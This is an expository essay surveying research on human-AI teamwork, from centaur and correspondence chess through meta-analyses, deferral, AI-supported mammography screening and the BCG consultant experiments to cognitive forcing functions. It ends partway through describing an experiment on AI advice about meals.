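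Engines had occasionally beaten the centaurs even in the early years. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first in the preliminary stage of the sixth tournament. An engine won a 2017 freestyle tournament, and the best centaur came third.

### Which skills still counted

If Kasparov was right about process, chess skill should matter less once everyone has an engine. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, tested this by following 112 players across tournaments with and without engines. In ordinary games, a player rated 183 points higher was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur games, a higher rating had no detectable effect on winning and only slightly reduced the risk of losing. The engine's rating did not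 predict results either, perhaps because anyone could download a top engine.

An earlier record in centaur chess that was one standard deviation better predicted a chance of winning 7.6 percentage points higher. Using past results to predict later ones is partly circular, so the researchers also counted how many different engines each player had used. Players who had used more engines lost less often. Of the 12 tournament winners whose backgrounds the researchers could trace, 10 had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, and those six averaged 1,994, roughly the level of a strong club player.

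These findings support Kasparov's view that working with an engine is a separate skill. They do not show that chess knowledge is useless, because the study covered only members of the international chess federation, who presumably all knew the game fairly well. Krakowski and colleagues also compared centaurs with one another, so they could not tell whether any centaur played better than its engine would have alone.

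Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) studied that question with simulated teams in *Modeling the Centaur*. In place of a human they used Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a person rated 1900. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself. When the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. The table shows the share of points each player or team scored across 1,000 games against an opposing engine, when Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

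| Player or team | Share of points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine | 48–50% |
| Team managed by a program trained to choose between the two | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

At its deepest setting, the strong engine would have scored 94% playing alone, but it was a mediocre manager. It rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela would be playing. The trained manager had much less chess knowledge but had learned which of the two to rely on in which positions.

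The oracle could simulate the rest of the game after each proposed move, including the opponent's replies. When Shoresh and Loewenstein made Leela much stronger than Maia, neither of the realistic managers could beat Leela playing alone, but the oracle still could. It rarely chose Maia's move, and apparently did so when the choice mattered most.

This suggests that complementarity, where a team does better than its better member, is possible even with a much stronger engine. However, no real player can foresee an opponent's replies, as an oracle can. The experiment also does not show that the gain depended on Maia's human style, because it did not test whether an oracle would also gain from a second engine's suggestions. It does suggest that centaurs lost ground because the occasions for overruling engines become rarer and harder to recognise as engines improve.

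Programs can now do some of that choosing themselves. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* describes a system that combines up to ten AI players trained for different strategies and switches to another when one gets stuck. It played better than AlphaZero, one of the strongest engines, did on its own.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move, and the international federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. If people can still improve on an engine, they should have their best chance here.

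Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence chess championship, used to win by looking further ahead than the engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, gives an example from an opening analysed in a 2014 book. The book recommended castling, and engines rated the resulting ending highly because White was a pawn up, although Black could always hold a draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning ending beyond the engines' search horizon.

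He believes that engines based on neural networks have since removed most such chances. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, while Edwards won the 32nd with just two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error.

In another game from that final, Edwards planned to lure one of Black's pawns forward in four steps, then break through with his rooks. The second step took 37 moves. He thought he could force the third, but only by going more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw. He tried something else and drew. His plan may well have reached further ahead than the engines could search, but he did not complete it, so we don't know whether it would have worked.

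The next final produced no wins by play. It began in November 2022 and ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025). All 10 wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov. The ten opponents who received those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title.

The ICCF found only 15 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final, instead of 17, and Tani proposed postponing the 35th. But people have not given up on correspondence chess in general. The federation's norm tournaments, in which players can earn titles, had about 6% more entrants in 2024 than in 2023.

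### What a direct test would need

The human may still add something despite the 126 draws, because both sides in each game were a person with an engine. If both people improved on their engines by the same amount, their contributions would cancel out. Chess also probably ends in a draw when neither side makes a serious mistake, so a team that understands a position better may still be unable to win it. Among the players Krakowski and colleagues studied, 39% of games without engines were draws, compared with 54% of centaur games and 77% of games engines played by themselves.

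The draws suggest that the finalists differed little in what they could add. If some had been much better at guiding an engine, they should have won at least a few games.

A direct test of what the human adds would match an engine against the same engine with a person's help. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) reviewed 84 recent lines of chess research and found that human–AI collaboration had received relatively little attention. They also warn that evidence of people playing better with a machine does not show that the team is better than the machine alone.

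Both sides would need the same hardware and thinking time, and an equal number of games with White. The organisers would also have to decide whether opening preparation counts as human help, since the engines that played "alone" in 2014 used opening books that people had prepared. They could reduce draws by starting from unbalanced positions and having each side play both colours.

Even so, the match might have to be very long. If 95% of games between equal sides end in draws, and the person turns one draw in 50 into a win and never does any harm, the organisers would need roughly 1,500 games for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 33rd correspondence final had 136 games and took almost three years.

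## When a human and a machine together beat either alone

Chess engines play so well that a person's help is hard to detect even over hundreds of games. In most other work, people and machines are closer in ability and often make different mistakes, so the person has more to contribute. Researchers call it augmentation when people do better with a machine than without it, and complementarity when the team also beats the machine working alone, which is harder to achieve. Success at this depends largely on what happens when the person and the machine disagree.

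### Settling disagreements

Suppose a person and a machine separately answer the same 100 two-option questions, with these results.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 |

The machine scores 80 and the person 70. They give the same answer to 70 questions, and 60 of those answers are right. On the other 30 they disagree, so exactly one of them is right. If the person settles each disagreement correctly with probability *q*, the team can expect to get

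60 + 30*q*

questions right. That exceeds the machine's 80 only if *q* is greater than two thirds. Even someone who settled every disagreement correctly would score only 90, because nothing alerts the team to the 10 questions on which both are wrong.

Two thirds is a harder standard than it looks. The machine is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so a person who always accepts its answer reaches two thirds without any thought, and the team scores 80. The team would score 75 if the person chose by tossing a coin, and 70 if the person always kept their own answer.

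The team beats the machine only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. If the person overrides the machine nine times and is right six times, the team gains six correct answers and loses three, for a score of 83. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, about two-thirds of overrides rejected correct advice, so the participants would have scored higher by accepting all of the machine's advice.

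A team can pass this test and still over-rely on the machine, as Ana did in the earlier example.

More generally, let *M* be the number of questions that only the machine gets right and *H* the number that only the person gets right. If the machine is stronger, the team can beat it only if the person settles more than *M*/(*M* + *H*) of the disagreements correctly, and then by at most *H* questions. Both the threshold and the maximum gain depend on how much the errors overlap. If the person and the machine still scored 70 and 80 but made errors independently, *H* would be 14 instead of 10, and the threshold would fall from 67% to 63%. If the person were right only where the machine was also right, *H* would be zero, and the team could not beat the machine even if the person settled every disagreement correctly.

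*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) analyses the same kind of two-option problem and also considers how well each side's confidence tracks whether its answer is right. When the person and the machine disagree, confidence is often the only clue to which is right. If the machine's confidence is as high when it is wrong as when it is right, it doesn't help the person find the machine's errors.

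### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that reported scores for people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments provided 370 comparisons. To combine scores on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outscored about 74% of people without it. But the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, so the experiments found augmentation without complementarity.

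The average conceals large differences between kinds of experiment.

| Experiments | Team compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human stronger than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI stronger than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People choose from a fixed set of options in a decision task and produce something open-ended in a creation task. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists spotting deepfakes and diagnosing patients as decisions, and summarising social media posts and generating images as creation. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that creation goes better because it mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole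 decision, duplicating the work instead of dividing it.

That explanation is plausible, but the evidence on creation tasks comes from only 34 comparisons. The gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks probably is not.

The relative strength of the human and the AI mattered more. One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each.

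| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. The earlier formula allows a rough check, if we assume that people and the AI made their errors independently. People correctly settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI over hotel reviews, but needed 69% to beat it. With the birds, they picked the right answer in about 86% of the cases where only they or the AI had it, and needed only 61% to improve on their own score. This fits the suggestion well, since people who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little to go on when the AI disagrees with them.

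How much weight people give the AI's advice may also matter, because in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Giving the advice too little weight, as radiologists did with an AI's predictions, does little harm when the person is better at the task than the AI, but much more when the AI is better.

Comparing teams with the better partner is also slightly biased against the teams. Researchers pick the better partner using the same noisy scores they then compare with the team's, so when the partners are about equally good, the one that scores higher has probably been a little lucky. This could hardly explain the losses where the AI was much better than the person. The estimated gain over people alone may be too high, since smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished.

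### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Many of the experiments gave people the AI's reasons or its confidence, but neither significantly changed the team's performance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, suspected that participants had too little chance to learn how to use this information. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical participant answered about 30 questions in one session without practice, and only 10 of the papers included groups who learned the right answer after each question.

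When people had explanations but no such feedback, teams did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, teams tended to do better than that partner (*g* = +0.30), but the plausible range was −0.18 to +0.48, so there may have been no gain. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

People plausibly need feedback to learn which explanations accompany errors. But none of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so Berger and colleagues compared different studies with different tasks. Ten papers are also too few to rule out other reasons for the difference. Their finding is still a good reason to run an experiment that varies feedback, and not to conclude from the meta-analysis that explanations are useless.

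### Newer evidence on generative AI

The 106 experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of them used systems that sort cases into categories and came before today's language models. Results showed some sign of improvement over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 found no overall gain or loss compared with the better partner alone.

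That improvement does not seem to have continued. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. By late October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53), and teams again did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35). Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the loss to −0.20.

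Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, so the loss was measured in a small and perhaps unusual minority. AI agents carried out the search, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which is enough to catch gross failures but not to estimate the error rate well. Reassuringly, though, they got much the same result as in 2024, when people had done this work.

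In the new analysis, teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations. These comparisons are between studies, and the researchers tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the associations may be due to chance.

The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind the current ones. But better models won't necessarily produce better teams. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone easily outscored the doctors who used it, so a stronger model would have widened the gap unless the doctors had also followed its advice more often.

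A person and a language model together can do better than either alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested three arrangements, in which a conventional planning algorithm gave its recommendation to a person, to a language model, or to a language model whose output then went to a person. The third arrangement scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the other two, a gain of about 10%. Differences between participants are very unlikely to explain the gain. But the experiment covered only three patterns of demand, and the team might not do as well on others.

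### Deferral

Most of these experiments showed people the AI's answer in every case and let them decide. Deferral avoids many disagreements by assigning each case to either the person or the AI. It requires an algorithm that estimates which of them is more likely to be right in each case.

Developers start with past cases for which they know the right answer, the machine's answer and a person's answer. From these they estimate how accurate the machine and the person are on cases with particular features. The algorithm then sends each new case to whichever has the higher estimated accuracy. Developers can also take the person's time into account by sending the person only those cases where the expected gain is large enough. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) for work on learning such rules, and Wilder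 and colleagues (2020) for training models to complement the people they work with.

Suppose the 100 questions from the first example include 25 that are recognisably unusual.

| | Ordinary questions | Unusual questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Only the machine right | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Only the person right | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

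The machine gets 68 of the ordinary questions right and the person gets 52, so the machine should answer those. The person should answer the unusual ones, where they get 18 right and the machine gets 12. Dividing the questions this way gives a score of 86, and the person answers only 25 questions. If the person instead reviewed all the machine's answers, they would have to settle 26 of the 30 disagreements correctly to reach 86.

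Deferral also protects against automation bias if the person answers the deferred questions without seeing the machine's answers, because there is no wrong advice to follow. But no person checks the machine's answers to the remaining questions. The machine makes seven errors on these ordinary questions, and nobody can catch them, although the person would have answered two of the seven correctly.

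The gain depends entirely on recognising the unusual questions beforehand. If they look like all the others, the algorithm can't pick them out to send to the person. Its estimate of the person's accuracy may also be wrong, because that accuracy was measured on a normal mix of cases. Someone who now receives only unusual ones might do worse, or might improve with practice.

A team can instead divide each case into parts, with a person doing some and the machine the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that fixed this division in advance. The average effect in those experiments was slightly positive (*g* = +0.22), but the confidence interval, from −0.42 to +0.87, is too wide to tell whether the approach works.

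Another option is to let an algorithm settle the disagreements. In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) argue for "centaurs", models that learn from human intuition as well as data. In research with the Mayo Clinic, a centaur predicted which transplant patients would need to return to hospital better than the best algorithm without human input, which in turn did better than the best human experts. This is useful evidence that experts can have knowledge that a more accurate algorithm lacks, though it comes from Saghafian's own laboratory. A hospital that adopted such a model would still have to decide whether doctors could overrule it.

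### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Swedish breast screening was a very large test of dividing work by case. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, an AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, examinations scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

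This is only partly deferral, because a radiologist still read every examination and the AI determined how much human attention each one got. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, which implies that roughly one in eight examinations went to a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to the usual two readers. They then waited two years to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

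| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The study mainly tested whether more cancers would be missed with less human reading. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about a third lower to nearly a fifth higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result meets that standard. It does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* appeared under a heading about fewer missed cases.

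Most of the rise in sensitivity reflects extra detection at screening. Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, while 11 fewer appeared afterwards. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78%. Early detection often helps, and some of the extra cancers might otherwise not have been found until the next screening. But some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The European panel thinks benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

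The trial is strong evidence for augmentation. Radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, cleared healthy women equally often and did much less reading. The trial can't show complementarity, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the examinations and how much from marking them.

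The result is compatible with the experiments in which readers missed more cancers when the software left them unmarked. Radiologists in Sweden may also have missed some cancers because the software didn't mark them, while its marks and scores helped them find a larger number of others.

### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The Swedish system could sort examinations because the AI gave each one a score that predicted cancer well. Office workers with a chatbot usually have to guess which tasks it does well. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they guess wrong. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what an AI can and can't do. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a person may fall on opposite sides of it.

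The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. The others had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with the April 2023 version of GPT-4, or with that same version and an introduction to writing good prompts.

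On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the work and did it 25.1% faster. Graders gave them average scores of 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for consultants without AI. Consultants who had done worse on an initial task without AI gained the most.

The brand task went the other way.

| | Correct recommendation |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% |
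| With GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting | 60.0% |

The spreadsheet for this task looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to overlook the importance of these details, and many consultants followed its answer. The introduction to prompting did not help and may have made their answers worse, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

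Graders who did not know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones. A manager might therefore have had more trouble spotting errors in them than in recommendations the consultants wrote without AI.

The researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would fail without a good deal of human guidance. A single task of this kind shows that access to AI can make skilled people worse at their own job, but not how often it does. A current model might well solve the task. The experiment also had no AI-only group, and the researchers had chosen the shoe tasks partly because GPT-4 did them well from simple prompts, so it is unclear how much the consultants added.

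### Centaurs, cyborgs and self-automators

*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) later examined nearly 5,000 exchanges between 244 consultants and GPT-4. These appear to be the consultants who had AI in the brand task. About half had received the introduction to prompting, but all chose how much of the work to hand over, and they fell into three groups.

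| Style | Share | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Used the AI throughout, questioning and revising its output |
| Centaur | 14% | Kept control of the analysis and used the AI for selected parts |
| Self-automator | 27% | Handed over the whole task and changed little |

"Centaur" has a narrower meaning here than in chess.

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Cyborgs worked hard but did less well. Some asked GPT-4 to check its own answer and accepted its confident defence of a wrong recommendation. This kind of check takes effort but is unlikely to find the error. Both groups wrote more persuasive memos than the self-automators.

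Candelon and colleagues recommend the centaur style when accuracy matters most, but the evidence for this is weak. Only about 34 of the 244 consultants (14%) were centaurs, and because the consultants chose their own styles, the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with. More importantly, GPT-4 tended to be wrong on this task, so anyone who relied on it less had an advantage. On the shoe tasks, where its output was good, self-automators might have done as well as anyone in less time.

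The study also reports that cyborgs learned more about using AI, centaurs learned more about the business problem, and self-automators learned little about either. If that is right, an employer might prefer people to stay involved even in work the AI does well. But a single task gives little time to judge what someone has learned, and people keener to learn may have chosen to be more involved.

### When the machine improves

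A division of work that suits one version of a machine may not suit the next. Suppose the person in the first example keeps scoring 70 while the machine improves, and continues to answer correctly half the questions the machine gets wrong. The two still disagree on 30 questions in 100, but the person is right on fewer of those as the machine improves.

| Machine's score alone | Disagreements in which the person is right | Share the person must settle correctly to beat the machine | Most the team can gain |
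|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 of 30 | 67% | 10 |
| 90 | 5 of 30 | 83% | 5 |
| 96 | 2 of 30 | 93% | 2 |

A person who settles 75% of disagreements correctly adds 2.5 questions to the first machine's score but lowers the 96% machine's score by 5.5. They still do better with the 96% machine than alone, so they and their employer might not notice the loss. This may be why the experiments so often find augmentation even though the team scores lower than the AI alone.

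Selective arrangements can last longer if somebody keeps them up to date. In the deferral example, the person took the 25 unusual questions because the person got 18 right and the machine only 12. If a new version of the machine gets 20 right, sending all 25 to the person produces two fewer correct answers than leaving them to the machine. The person may still be better on a smaller group, such as five questions that depend on information the machine doesn't have, but finding that group requires new data. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly warn that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

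A new version of an AI may also improve on some cases but not others. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied an older and a newer version of a screening AI to past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under the Swedish rule, the share of these cancers that only one radiologist would read would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are harder to find at screening. A clinic that reduced human reading because the new version was better overall would have no reason to expect it to catch more interval cancers.

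Vaccaro and her colleagues point out that a person who lowers a team's average accuracy may still be worth keeping if they prevent rare errors that do great harm. That person needs to be good at recognising those errors, which is a different skill from being right most often.

An organisation can tell when to change the division of work between a person and a machine only if it knows how well each does now. Once people always see the machine's answer as they work, their results no longer show how they would do alone. One remedy is to have them answer a small random sample of cases without seeing the machine's output, then compare their answers and the machine's with the outcome. This would take some working time, but it would show which cases people still do better and give them practice at working unaided.

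## Cognitive forcing functions: origin, designs and the first AI experiment

A cognitive forcing function is a step that designers build into the moment of decision to interrupt quick acceptance and make the person think about the case. One example is having people answer a case before they see the machine's output. They may then use that output more carefully, because they have their own opinion to compare it with. The idea began in product design and reached AI through emergency medicine.

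### From physical barriers to rules for thinking

In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the psychologist Donald Norman describes a forcing function as a constraint that stops people from taking the next step until they get the current one right. For example, a driver can't shift an automatic car out of Park without pressing the brake. In many public buildings in the United States, a gate on the ground-floor landing keeps people fleeing a fire from continuing down to the basement.

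These devices protect even someone who isn't thinking, but people often disable them if they are a nuisance. A dead man's switch, for instance, stops a machine when the operator lets go, and some operators tied it down or put a weight on it. Designers then made versions that require repeated presses or answers to queries. Norman regards the stair gate as a good compromise, because it makes people notice that they are leaving the ground floor but is not annoying enough for them to prop it open. People can also come to depend on a forcing function. Norman closes programs without saving his work, because he knows that a message will ask whether to save it.

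The emergency physician Pat Croskerry adapted the idea to diagnosis in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003). He argued that most diagnostic errors in emergency departments are errors of thinking, and that doctors can prevent many of them by monitoring how they reason. A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that doctors apply to themselves to prevent such errors. For example, a doctor might make it a rule to look for another injury after finding one fracture on an X-ray.

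*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) ranks forcing functions by how much force they apply. Removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards makes one dangerous mistake impossible. An "if this, then that" rule applies less force, and gentle encouragement applies less still. The rule works only if doctors have learned it and deliberately apply it. They are probably least likely to remember it when they are tired and the department is crowded, which is when they need it most.

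### Teaching about bias and changing the moment of decision

Hospitals can teach doctors about bias and rely on them to remember it, or they can add a step to the decision itself. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014), in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, tested teaching with 191 final-year medical students. A 90-minute seminar, with practice cases and feedback, taught 145 of them about two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and settling on a common diagnosis when an uncommon one was correct. The other 46 had the time for private study. More than three weeks later, all the students diagnosed cases designed to provoke these errors.

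The seminar made no detectable difference. In cases with two correct diagnoses, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. In cases where the correct diagnosis was uncommon, 45% of each group found it. In cases with only one correct diagnosis, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named a second one that did not exist. So some students stopped searching too early, but many also kept searching and could not tell whether a second diagnosis existed.

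The study could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it may have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers also trained the first eight groups of students to come through the department and used the next three for comparison, rather than randomising them. They suggested that students may lack the experience to make quick, intuitive diagnoses, which would leave little for the training to interrupt. If so, experienced doctors might benefit more.

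Other attempts at teaching have worked better. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and then made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study by Chew and colleagues in which medical students who were taught about bias did better than a comparison group on five cases. But both studies used cases built around particular biases, which may have reminded participants of what they had just learned.

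Adding a step at the moment of decision should avoid the problem of forgetting, but the evidence for it is also mixed. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten online cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. Before moving on from each case, the checklist group had to answer whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be.

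People with the checklist got 2.8 cases right on average, and those without it got 3.1. The confidence interval is compatible with a benefit of at most about half a case in ten. The checklist group took 8% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether participants had clicked through the checklist without thinking, as programmers do with approval requests. About three-quarters of the people who started the study dropped out or gave unusable answers, so those who remained may not be typical. In separate interviews, doctors who tried the checklist liked it and felt that it made them more thoughtful, but such impressions are weak evidence that it works.

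Going back over the findings of a case may help more than answering general questions about one's own thinking. The review *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports that this kind of reflection improved junior doctors' accuracy. However, a 2018 study, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, found no improvement. This may be because reflection helps only people who know enough to recognise what they overlooked.

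Checklists have a much better record in surgery and intensive care, where studies cited by Croskerry and colleagues found fewer deaths and infections. However, those checklists mostly remind staff to do specific things, so their success is weak evidence that a checklist can improve someone's reasoning.

In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), Geoffrey Norman, who also worked on the Sherbino trial and is not the author of the design book, doubts the theory behind cognitive forcing functions. He argues that researchers have not established how much biases contribute to diagnostic errors. He concludes that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their medical knowledge has small but consistent benefits. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* (2025) points out that nearly all the evidence on either side comes from experiments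 and simulations.

### Why an interruption might help with AI

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied forcing functions to AI advice. They started from the theory of fast and slow thinking, later extended by Shaw and Nave, which holds that people seldom make the effort to think slowly. The theory implies that people form a general impression of how good an AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the AI's advice, rather than weighing each suggestion and the reasons for it. Explanations may then increase over-reliance, because people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

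If this is right, a better explanation does little for someone who doesn't read it. In the maze experiments, the highlighted route reduced over-reliance by making the AI's answer easier to check. A forcing function is meant to get people to check the answer even though doing so is as hard as before.

An interruption gives people more time to think, but whether they then find the error, as the theory assumes, depends on what they know. In a study of a Canadian medical licensing examination, members of Sherbino's group found that faster diagnoses tended to be more accurate, in both simple and complex cases. This suggests that extra time does not make up for missing knowledge. It does not show that slowing down does harm, because doctors who know the answer are probably also quicker to give it.

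Buçinca and colleagues also wrote that medical studies had found that interventions at the moment of decision worked better than teaching. The SLOW trial, which they did not discuss, is a reason to doubt that this is generally true.

### Three ways to interrupt

In the answer-first design, which Buçinca and colleagues called "update", a person chooses an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, and can then keep or change it. Green and Chen had found in 2019 that people made better decisions when they saw a recommendation after deciding for themselves. Some emergency doctors similarly avoid reading the nurse's notes until they have examined the patient. Buçinca and colleagues expected that people would be curious when the AI disagreed with them and would read its explanation. But someone in a hurry can enter any answer and then switch to the AI's.

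The "wait" design gives the same advice after a 30-second delay, during which the screen shows the case and a message that the AI is processing the image. The delay is meant to give people time to form their own view, which they can then compare with the AI's suggestion. Earlier research had found that people were more accurate with a slow algorithm. However, the design doesn't require people to think about the case while they wait.

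With the "on demand" design, the person sees the case and must click a button to see the advice. People sometimes resist unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea, so they may consider it more fairly if they asked for it. Buçinca and colleagues regarded this as a light form of forcing. If someone clicks the button immediately on every case, the design differs from an ordinary interface only by the extra click.

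Making people answer first resembles the car's brake interlock, because both enforce an order of steps. But none of these designs blocks a wrong answer the way the car blocks a wrong shift, because a designer who knew which answers were wrong would correct the AI instead. The designs also don't require people to give reasons for their answers, so they force a pause or an action but don't force people to think.

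### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the designs online with 199 paid participants. For each question, people saw a photograph of a meal and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten. They then chose a replacement from another list of about ten, ideally one low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. Someone guessing at random would get the ingredient right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

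A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. As an explanation, it estimated how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. It identified the right ingredient on 75% of questions. On the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the next highest. If it missed the rice on a plate, for example, rice would not appear in its list. People could therefore catch its errors by comparing the list with the photograph, which is much easier than checking most AI advice.

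Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of them were also told how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The rest used one of the three forcing designs. Each person used two different interfaces and answered 12 scored questions on each. The AI was wrong on three of every 12. The experiment also included three exploratory designs whose results the researchers did not report.

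The table combines the two ordinary interfaces and the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: chose the AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose some other wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: right ingredient and ideal replacement | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
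| All questions: right ingredient and ideal replacement | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Forcing clearly helped people find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. On these questions, people who saw the AI's advice with ordinary explanations did 41 percentage points worse than people without AI. Forcing recovered 19 of those points, slightly less than half, so people who used a forcing design still did about 22 points worse than people without AI.

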